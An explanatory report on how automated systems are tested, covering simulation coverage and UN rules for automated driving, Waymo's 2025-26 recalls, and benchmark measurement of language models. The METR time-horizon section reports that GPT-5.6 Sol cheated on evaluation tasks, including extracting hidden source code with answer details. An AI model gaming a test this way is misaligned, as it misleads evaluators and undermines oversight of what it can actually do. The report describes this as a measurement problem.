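The labels are only partly reliable. In a check of 141 events, two rounds of labelling gave the same category to only 41 percent of them. Both rounds labelled the same events as artefacts, and most of the differences were over which failures were duplicates. A count of artefacts by this method may therefore be repeatable, but a count of distinct failures is much less repeatable.

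In another experiment, Cui and colleagues made 360 requests to DriveArena, a system that combines simulated traffic with generated camera images. It fully completed 304. The completion rate was 97 percent for 5-second runs and 72 percent for 7.5-second runs. In one group of 15 requests, the driving software under test never responded, so those runs provide no evidence about its safety. The researchers don't claim that the completed runs looked realistic, so the 304 usable recordings may not show convincing rainy nights.

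They also propose ending testing once new runs add almost no valid coverage or new kinds of failure, the estimated failure rate is precise enough, and artefacts remain rare. In one demonstration, their method stopped after 66 runs. This rule helps avoid wasted runs, but it can't show that no failures remain. If the runs were random draws, a kind of failure that occurs in 1 percent of them would be missing from 66 runs about half the time (0.99⁶⁶ ≈ 0.52).

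### What the UN rules require

Regulators now have to judge evidence of all these kinds. In June 2026, the United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted two parallel texts on automated driving, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. According to UN News (2026), the UN body responsible expects common rules to prevent a patchwork of national ones, give manufacturers clarity and strengthen consumers' confidence.

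There are two texts because countries belong to two different agreements. Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified those members on 30 July, and the regulation takes effect after six months, probably at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object. A member that objects is not bound by it. The regulation covers cars, buses, vans, trucks and some light four-wheeled vehicles.

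The global regulation falls under a 1998 agreement that the United States belongs to. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road safety agency, explains that each member is expected to start the process of adopting all or part of such a regulation into its own law, or to explain in writing why it can't. American manufacturers therefore have no new duties until their government acts. China told other delegations in January that its own regulation builds on the draft and adds more detailed provisions, according to the meeting record in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

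Both texts centre on a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) gives a competent and careful human driver as the standard. The manufacturer must also run an audited safety management system throughout the product's life. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes a process in which an approval authority or other designated assessor reviews the safety case, and the evidence should come from simulation, track tests and real roads.

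A manufacturer that relies on simulation has to show that its tools are credible. In engineering, this usually means verification, which checks that the program calculates what its designers intended, and validation, which compares its results with measurements from real vehicles. The assessor still has to decide which purposes to trust the tools for, and how far to trust them beyond the conditions covered by real data. European regulators have some practice with this, since an EU regulation already contains criteria for judging virtual test results.

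The global regulation sets no single "bright-line" measure of performance and relies on the safety case instead, according to the law firm Sidley's analysis, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). To assess coverage, authorities check whether the manufacturer's scenarios include the conditions it could reasonably foresee. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) suggests judging this by the operating environment, the driving skills required, the types of scenario and the traffic rules. The draft states that none of these can document coverage on its own, and it sets no required percentage.

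Foretellix takes a stricter view in *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*. It argues that manufacturers must prove coverage of the operating domain with documented metrics and targets, and that miles driven don't count as evidence. It sells tools for this kind of testing, so it benefits if manufacturers agree. Even on its reading, someone has to choose the metric and the target, and the same thousand tests of a 10-factor domain can count as 0.01 percent or 100 percent coverage depending on the metric.

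The lack of a threshold is defensible, because a fixed percentage would tempt manufacturers to choose easy factors, and the testers interviewed by Song and colleagues knew of no figure that would be enough. But without a threshold, each assessor must decide by judgement, and two assessors could reach different conclusions from the same tests. The guidance does provide one useful check by letting assessors run their own confirmatory tests inside the operating domain, at its edge or outside it. A manufacturer therefore can't be sure of passing by preparing only for the scenarios in its safety case. Assessors may also run these tests in simulation if the tool can represent them.

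In October 2026, according to working papers listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), Britain pointed out that Regulation 185 contains requirements with no instructions for assessing them. Japan proposed discussing end-to-end driving systems separately, because their reasoning is hard to inspect and their behaviour is hard to reproduce. Li and colleagues found these systems failing easier scenarios after passing harder ones.

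Manufacturers must monitor their vehicles after release and report safety problems. Serious crashes are too rare to reveal a change in risk quickly, so the European Commission has looked for warning signs that occur more often. It tested some on American driving records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving fairly well, scoring 0.883 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But those records came from human drivers, and a fleet of automated vehicles might keep a generous distance and still crash for reasons this measure does not reflect. Manufacturers therefore need to investigate individual failures as well as watch the averages.

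## Waymo's simulations and its recalls of 2025 and 2026

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in American cities. It tests their software heavily in simulation and must report safety defects to NHTSA, so outsiders can see some of what the software later did in service. Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo filed at least five recalls over the way its cars drove. Manufacturers write their own recall reports, so the causes given are Waymo's account. Waymo owns all the cars and carries out the recalls by sending them new software or changing the rules on where and when they may drive, rather than by bringing them into a workshop.

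### What the World Model generates

When Waymo (2026) announced its World Model in February, its cars had driven nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles on real roads, and its software had driven billions of miles in simulation. The World Model is a learned simulator built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind program trained on a very large collection of videos to generate interactive 3D scenes. Waymo trained Genie 3 further to produce lidar data (distance measurements made with laser light) as well as camera images. Engineers can therefore simulate events that no Waymo car has recorded.

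Waymo's engineers can replay a recorded drive with a different decision, for instance to test whether the car could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding. Older methods rebuild the scene from recorded images, which break down when the simulated car strays far from the original route. The World Model generates what the cameras didn't record. Engineers can also move other road users, change the traffic lights, add fog or darkness by typing a request, or turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation with both camera and lidar data.

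Waymo's sample scenes include a tornado, an elephant, light snow on the Golden Gate Bridge, and a suburban cul-de-sac under standing water with furniture floating in it. Two months after the announcement, a Waymo car drove into floodwater. The announcement shows only what the model can generate. It does not describe which scenes the software had to pass before release, what counted as a pass, or how closely the generated sensor data match real data from a flooded street. Readers therefore cannot conclude that Waymo had covered floods in simulation and that the result failed to carry over. Likewise, no caption mentions a school bus or a traffic cone, but Waymo may well have simulated both.

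A failure on the road may therefore mean that Waymo never tested the condition, or that it tested the condition with a criterion that let the wrong behaviour pass. If the failure follows a repair, the repair may have worked only for cases like those that prompted it.

### School buses in Austin

Drivers in Texas must stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus that is showing its stop signals. Waymo's cars often stopped and then drove on too early. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of priority vehicles, such as buses. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method of predicting other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the way.

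Both features had a sensible purpose, and the fault appeared only when they worked together at a stopped bus. Any earlier successes at stopped buses came from the previous version of the software. Waymo found the first known case, from 22 September, through its own monitoring. It sent a correction to all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 police citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

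The recall report mentions a "successful validation" of the correction but does not describe the tests of the August release. If those tests included stopped buses, the simulated buses may not have triggered the faulty prediction, or the pass criterion may have been too weak. Fremont and colleagues required only that their car stay more than 2.5 metres from a pedestrian. A car that illegally passed a bus would meet that kind of criterion if no child were nearby.

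Violations continued after the correction. The city's school district, Austin ISD, complained that five had occurred after Waymo assured it on 5 November that updates were in place. Those five are weak evidence that the correction failed, since some cars did not receive it until 17 November. In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test in its parking lot. A district official told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed. A parking lot lacks the traffic of a real street, where the cars met buses from many directions. In the case that led NHTSA to investigate, for example, the car had come out of a side street and passed in front of the bus.

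A violation on 12 January 2026 had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s preliminary account. An empty Waymo car stopped for the bus on a dry road in clear daylight and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

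The November correction changed how the software ranked its own goals, so it could not prevent a human assistant from giving a wrong answer. Tests of the software alone would also miss this failure, because the assistants are part of the system that carries passengers.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of whether the correction was adequate. Most of the reported incidents occurred after Waymo said every car had the correction, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. The original fault was an interaction between software features, and at least one later failure was of a kind the correction did not address. Until NHTSA finishes its review, the public can't tell how many of the other later failures were repeats of the original fault.

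### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Fortune (2025) reported that some Waymo cars stopped in front of unlit traffic lights and others in the middle of intersections. Waymo temporarily suspended its service. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributed the wider gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of disabled lights.

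Waymo had prepared its cars to treat an unlit traffic light as a four-way stop and sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant. In an explanation quoted by InsideEVs, the company said its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day. But so many cars requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some cars stood still while they waited.

This kind of delay can start abruptly. Suppose the assistants can answer 40 requests a minute. If 35 arrive each minute, nobody waits long. If 50 arrive each minute, the backlog grows by 10 a minute and reaches 600 requests after an hour, or 15 minutes' work. A simulation of one car at one dark traffic light, in which the assistant answered promptly, would have shown no problem. The important condition was the state of the rest of the fleet, which is easy to leave off a list of factors that describes only one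 car's surroundings.

Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, also points out that some robotaxis were blocking others during the recovery, so assistants may have needed to move them in a particular order, which is difficult if the company manages each car separately. Waymo's explanation does not establish whether it had simulated a citywide outage. Such a simulation would have needed to model the assistants realistically, as well as the streets.

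### A flooded road at 40 miles per hour

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected that the water might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and described the defect as specific to higher-speed roads, where a car "may slow but not stop" for a flooded lane.

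The car had detected the water, so the failure was in its response. Stopping on a fast road is also dangerous, because the driver behind may not expect it. Waymo's engineers may have considered slowing down safer, in which case a simulated run where the car slowed and hit nothing would have counted as a pass. Or they may have tested floods mainly on slow streets, like the cul-de-sac in the announcement, and not tested deep water on roads with higher speed limits. Both explanations fit the recall report, and we would need the release tests and their pass criteria to tell which is right.

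Waymo responded the same day by restricting where and when its cars could drive, using weather-related controls and map changes. It was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the report in May.

### Police officers directing traffic

On 8 May 2026, a police officer directing traffic at an intersection signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it stopped at the line, according to Waymo's filing as reported in TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*. Passing traffic then hid the officer. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, the intersection looked clear, so the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction.

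The fault depended on the order of events. A test could combine the factors "officer directing traffic" and "view blocked" and still miss the fault if the officer was hidden from the start and never gave a signal. A test could also miss it by ending once the car stopped at the line, because the car would have obeyed up to that point. The public accounts don't show whether Waymo had tested this sequence.

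Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November and filed a recall on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The recall covers all 4,488 vehicles in Waymo's driverless fleet.

The day Waymo finished the update, one of its cars tried to pass patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a manoeuvre called a traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that officers switch on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass, for instance while colleagues clear debris ahead. Human drivers who have never seen a traffic break can usually work out what it means, but the update had addressed hand signals at intersections, and there is no reason to expect that to teach a car what weaving patrol cars mean.

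### Closed freeway lanes, four times in one year

Waymo opened its freeway service to the public in November 2025. Co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana said that "the edge cases are different" on freeways, and an engineering director noted that construction and police activity can differ there too (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). The later failures therefore involved a kind of condition that Waymo had identified before launch.

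The table uses NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) for the spring incidents. For the autumn incidents, it uses Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) and Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What the cars did | What Waymo did next |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six passed ramp closure signs and entered planned construction zones in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures |
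| 18 May | Seven drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Restricted freeway driving again, began updating the software on 16 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight incidents in closed freeway lanes | Changed the operating domain on 6 November to reduce encounters with closures |
| 9 November | Three drove through sections marked off with cones | Stopped driverless freeway service nationwide the following week |

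In Phoenix, the cars did not recognise the closure signs. In the Bay Area, according to the recall report, they gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. Failing to recognise a closure and giving it too little priority need different tests. If a car does not recognise a row of cones, engineers need to show it more kinds of closure. If it recognises the cones but swerves through them to avoid something else, engineers need to change how the software ranks dangers, and perhaps what counts as a pass in simulation.

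The June update, part of a recall of 3,871 vehicles, addressed both causes. It improved recognition, gave construction zones more priority, and slowed the cars when they detected that they might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote assistants to help. Yet the cars entered closed lanes 11 more times that autumn. Waymo attributed these incidents to "unusual circumstances", and by late November it was still working on a remedy.

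The most natural explanation is that the repair did not carry over to other closures, but the incident counts are not enough to measure how far it fell short because they leave out the closures that the cars handled correctly. Waymo's driverless fleet grew by about 18 percent between the April and November recalls, from 3,791 to 4,488 vehicles, and the company expanded its California service area in August. The cars may have encountered many more closures in the autumn and failed at a smaller share of them.

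The incidents also came in clusters, with five on one day in Phoenix, seven on one day in the Bay Area and three on 9 November. Cars running the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same roadworks, unlike human drivers, whose mistakes vary. The 24 incidents may therefore represent only a few distinct conditions. They also show that one gap in testing can cause several failures across a fleet before anyone has time to respond.

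### Crash rates compared with human drivers

During the same period, Waymo reported an excellent average. It claims 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries, according to Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. It counts crashes over its rider-only miles, which are miles with no human driver in the car, and compares the rate with a human benchmark that it describes as statistically comparable:

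reduction = 1 − (Waymo's crashes per mile) / (human drivers' crashes per mile)

A reduction of 95 percent means one serious crash over a distance in which human drivers would have 20. The figure depends on the human crash rate used for comparison, which should come from the same kinds of road in the same cities. Human drivers also leave many minor crashes unreported, which makes their crash rate look lower than it is and understates Waymo's advantage.

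Outsiders have found some support for these claims. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reported that in late 2025 Waymo claimed 91 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92 percent fewer with injured pedestrians, and that analyses by the news site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI supported its claim to be safer than human drivers. An analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. Waymo's accidents in Los Angeles tripled in 2025, but its fleet had grown.

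Deaths are too rare for a similar comparison. Waymo had driven nearly 200 million miles by February 2026, fewer than the 275 million without a death that Kalra and Paddock calculated as the minimum.

Waymo's average can be good despite the repeated failures, partly because the failures are rare. Waymo says it provides over half a million trips a week, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). At that rate, it would have provided about 2.9 million trips in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November, with one closed-lane incident in roughly every 260,000 trips.

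The crash rate also leaves these failures out, because none of the 11 incidents or the school-bus violations that Waymo linked to its software fault caused a collision. Most of the miles behind the rate probably come from ordinary streets, since Waymo had already driven 100 million miles by July 2025, months before it opened freeways to the public. The rate is therefore weak evidence of how safely the cars drive on freeways.

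Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, objects to Waymo answering complaints about school buses with its overall record. He argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that a good record does not excuse exposing children to "avoidable danger" after at least two failed attempts at a fix. Waymo claims that its cars also do better than human drivers around school buses. Human drivers do not set a high standard, as the five who drove past the bus on 12 January show. Testing Waymo's claim would require knowing how often its cars and human drivers each pass a stopped bus, per bus encountered. Even if Waymo is right, Koopman's objection has some force, because a company that knows of a specific fault can keep its cars away from the place or time where it matters. Austin ISD had demanded that Waymo stop driving during the hours when children travel to and from school, but Waymo refused.

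### Keeping cars out of conditions they handle badly

A company can narrow a car's operating domain by removing conditions where performance is poor or unknown, instead of widening its test coverage. If a car never drives in a condition where it fails, that condition no longer affects its average or worst-case performance, and nobody needs to test it. Waymo chose this approach for floods and freeways.

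Such limits work only if the company can keep the cars within them. Freeways are easy to exclude because they don't move and the cars carry detailed maps. Floods are harder to exclude because a storm can fill one underpass and leave the next one dry. In May 2026, after the April restrictions, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The limits had not kept the cars out of floodwater, although these may have been slower streets than the recall covered.

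Lane closures can change every night. Waymo narrowed its operating domain on 6 November to avoid them, but three days later three cars drove into closed lanes. If such limits keep cars away from 90 percent of closures, they cut the expected number of failures by about 90 percent, but a car that meets one of the remaining closures is no safer than before. To avoid those too, it needs the ability it lacked before the limits, which is to recognise a closure as it approaches.

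On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) chose the boundary that is easier to enforce and barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". It cited three cars that had entered a construction zone on US Route 101 on 5 November and the car that tried to pass the traffic break the next day. It noted that these incidents had occurred despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo's corrective action. According to Freedom Bunker, rules the DMV adopted in April let it impose such targeted limits, so it could close the freeways to Waymo without ending the rest of the service.

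Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets too, although the order applies only in California. It continues to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* notes that the restriction can change the routes, length and cost of trips. Avoiding freeways may also shift some risk, since cars then spend more time on streets with school buses and police officers directing traffic.

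The DMV will review the ban once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The DMV has not publicly set a pass mark. As with simulated cases, about 3,000 closures without a failure would support a claim that a car enters fewer than one in 1,000, but only if they were a random sample of the closures Waymo's cars will meet in service, including those in the unusual circumstances that Waymo blamed in November.

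## Language models: from benchmark tasks to untested uses

Waymo and its regulators can at least name the conditions that its taxis meet, such as freeways, floods and school buses. Nobody has such a list for a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text and that people use to draft contracts, debug software or ask about a rash. Developers test these models on *benchmarks*, fixed collections of tasks with a scoring rule. Without a list of uses, testers have no operational profile to sample from and no total to measure coverage against, so a benchmark score is an average over whatever tasks its creators collected.

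A model's average score on a benchmark is a poor guide to how it will do on any single task. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model, scored 79.8 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) point out in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that this figure does not give an informed estimate of the model's chance of solving a particular problem from the set, even one that is plainly very easy or very hard. The figure also poorly predicts how the model will do on other mathematics benchmarks.

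### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

A benchmark score also depends on the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the test. The harness gives the model the current state of the task, carries out the model's actions, and determines what information from earlier steps remains available to it.

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small turn-based games that come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for OpenAI's flagship model, both published on the same day in September 2026. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the Standard harness, which keeps only the notes the model chooses to write down. It scored 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations to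 fit its context window.

Each score is the best of several runs in which the model used different amounts of reasoning.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

More reasoning made almost no difference to scores with the Provider Adapter, but with the Standard harness scores varied by 45 points and did not rise steadily. A tester who had tried only the "none" and "medium" reasoning settings with the Standard harness would have interpolated a score of about 37 percent for "low", which is 20 points too high.

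ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter to see what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it. The Provider Adapter score is more relevant to a business that uses those features, and the Standard score to one that connects the model to its own simpler software. The harness is therefore one of the conditions in the operating domain.

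OpenAI had found the same effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, when its researchers let the model retain its reasoning and condense long conversations (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). With these settings, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra confirm that these features can matter a great deal.

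Press reports then compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent. Sol's score, however, came from the Standard harness, according to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which admits that TNW made the same mistake. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent. This is still eight times Sol's score, but the test covers only games with fixed rules and definite goals, which ARC Prize itself says do not represent the complexity of the real world.

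### Time horizons at the edge of a task suite

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's *50 percent time horizon* as the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. Task length here means how long the task takes a human, not how long the model works on it.

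METR's researchers time skilled people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, run the model on the same tasks, and fit a curve to its results. In simplified form, the curve is:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h/t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, p(t) is the model's chance of success, h is its horizon, and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 8 hours and β is 0.7, the model succeeds on about 80 percent of two-hour tasks, 50 percent of eight-hour tasks and 20 percent of 32-hour tasks. If the suite has plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than eight hours, testers can locate the horizon by interpolation.

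METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put the best models' horizons at around 110 minutes and estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By February 2026, METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, but *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Testers need tasks that a model fails to solve before they can put an upper limit on its horizon, and Opus could solve some of the hardest tasks in the suite.

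METR had already added longer tasks in its January update, which enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people at least 8 hours from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). But only five take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above that length were unreliable.

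Five tasks are very weak evidence about long tasks in general. If a model solves three of them, its true success rate on tasks of that length could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. METR runs each task six times, but repeated runs don't add new tasks. If a model solves nearly everything in the suite, its success rate falls to 50 percent only beyond the longest tasks, so the estimate of where that happens depends on the assumed shape of the curve. Lind's low-speed flutter data had a similar gap.

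The human times are uncertain too. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting errors in these times might lower the horizons of leading models by about 30 percent, but it could not rule out any reduction from 0 to 60 percent.

With GPT-5.6 Sol, the scoring rule mattered even more. METR (2026) detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. The model's horizon was either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, a 24-fold difference, depending on how METR treated the cheating attempts. METR considers neither figure a reliable measure of the model's capabilities.

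Even a well-measured horizon describes a group of tasks better than it describes any single task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour task given to GPT-5 was therefore often almost certain to succeed or almost certain to fail. The user could not tell which from the task's length, because length leaves out much of what makes a task hard for the model.

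### Work outside the test suite

Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work. In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) reports that horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. By that ratio, a model with a five-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of 3 to 7.5 minutes on these tasks. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, so progress carries over better than the horizons themselves.

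Most of METR's tasks are self-contained and have results that a program can check. Real jobs often involve other people, unstated background knowledge and changing goals. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that, because of such differences, the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether models will replace large numbers of workers.

That criticism goes too far, because METR's time horizons do track real improvement on a demanding set of programming tasks. But METR accepts much of it. Its researchers found that models did worse on messier tasks, and that their success rate dropped substantially when testers judged the whole piece of work instead of relying on automatic checks.

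OpenAI has measured its agents (language models that carry out tasks with software tools) on its own researchers' work. *Research acceleration* estimates that the share of tasks the agents completed on their own rose between March and October 2026.

| Time a person would need | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success depended at least as much on the kind of task as on its length. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring model training, 35 percent of those that involved starting it, and 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users.

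An agent that completes fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks has a 50 percent horizon well below the 16 hours that METR gave for Mythos. Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what models can do in real research, and that the gap is growing. The comparison is imperfect because Mythos is another company's model and OpenAI estimates both the success rates and the human times. OpenAI's researchers also choose which tasks to give to agents, and may choose harder ones as the agents improve. Still, these figures come from actual use, unlike benchmark results.

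METR has since extended its tests to less tidy work. Its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 used only five tasks, such as competing to speed up the training of a small language model and assessing a set of conceptual arguments (METR, 2026). On 20 November, METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

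Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities kept growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models heavily on problems with checkable answers, so high scores on such problems are weak evidence about work where nobody can easily check the result.

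### A common factor behind many benchmarks

Despite these differences, models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. This makes it possible to predict some scores without running the test. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model one number for general capability. The index comes from a statistical model in which each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope:

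logit(s) = α × (C − D)

Here s is the model's score as a fraction, C is its capability, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The logit, ln(s/(1 − s)), maps scores between 0 and 1 onto the whole number line, as the probit does. A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores together.

Suppose a model has a capability of 3 on some scale, and a benchmark it has not been tested on has a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 1. The logit is then 1, so the predicted score is 73 percent. If the difficulty were 4, the predicted score would be 27 percent.

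The formula also implies a straight line like the one that Miller and colleagues found for image classifiers. If a model scores s₁ on one benchmark and s₂ on another, eliminating C gives:

logit(s₂) = (α₂/α₁) × logit(s₁) + α₂ × (D₁ − D₂)

The index has the same limitation. Testers can learn D and α for a new benchmark only by running some models on that benchmark, so it can't predict how well models will do at a kind of work nobody has tested.

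Language models' scores on different benchmarks are correlated, which fits two explanations. Models may be acquiring general skills, in which case progress should carry over to uses that no benchmark covers. Or developers may be working on all the popular benchmarks at once. Scores would then rise together even if the skills had little to do with each other, and other uses might improve much less.

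The factor also depends on which models and benchmarks go into the calculation. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in the *Nature* version of their study, criticise factor methods for this dependence, because AI models change so fast that the results soon become outdated. A single number also cannot represent a model whose abilities are uneven, since two models with the same index may fail at quite different things.

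### Rating what each task demands

Zhou and colleagues therefore rate both tasks and models on 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning, understanding text and judging what one does not know. Five cover fields of knowledge, and the last two cover how unusual a task is and how long it takes. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to "5+", and every level has a written description and three examples.

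The method has four steps:

1. A language model, GPT-4o, reads each task and rates its demand on every scale. Zhou and colleagues did this for 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people.
2. The model under evaluation answers all the questions.
3. For each scale, the researchers plot its success rate against the level of demand, leaving out questions that demand more on any other scale. They fit an S-shaped curve, and the level at which success falls to 50 percent is the model's ability on that scale. The 18 abilities form its *ability profile*.
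4. To predict success on a new question, a program called an assessor uses the question's ratings and what it has learned from that model's earlier successes and failures. It also takes into account how easy the answer is to guess.

In the third step, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 in the natural sciences and answered 62 percent of the relevant questions correctly. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would have lowered its average to below 40 percent, but its success rate at each difficulty level, and so its ability, would have stayed the same. Ability therefore depends much less on the mix of questions than the average does.

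Profiles can explain results that seem to conflict. DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, a small reasoning model, scored 90.5 percent on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K but 13.3 percent on another, OlymMATH Hard. Its abilities in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning were 4.5, 4.3 and 4.2. A typical GSM8K problem requires only levels 2, 1 and 0 on those scales, whereas OlymMATH Hard problems require about 4 and sometimes 5.

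Zhou and colleagues tested the assessor on 15 language models, using a score called AUROC to measure how well it told successes from failures. If you pick at random one question the model answered correctly and one it got wrong, the AUROC is the chance that the assessor gave the first a higher probability of success. Guessing gives 0.5, and so does predicting the model's average accuracy for every question.

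| Questions the assessor had to predict | AUROC | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 1 point |
| Questions from tasks left out of its training | 0.81 | 2 points |
| Questions from whole benchmarks left out of its training | 0.75 | 4 points |

The calibration error is the typical difference between predicted and actual success rates for groups of questions with similar predictions. If the assessor predicts a 70 percent success rate for a group and the model answers 66 percent of the questions correctly, the error for that group is 4 percentage points.

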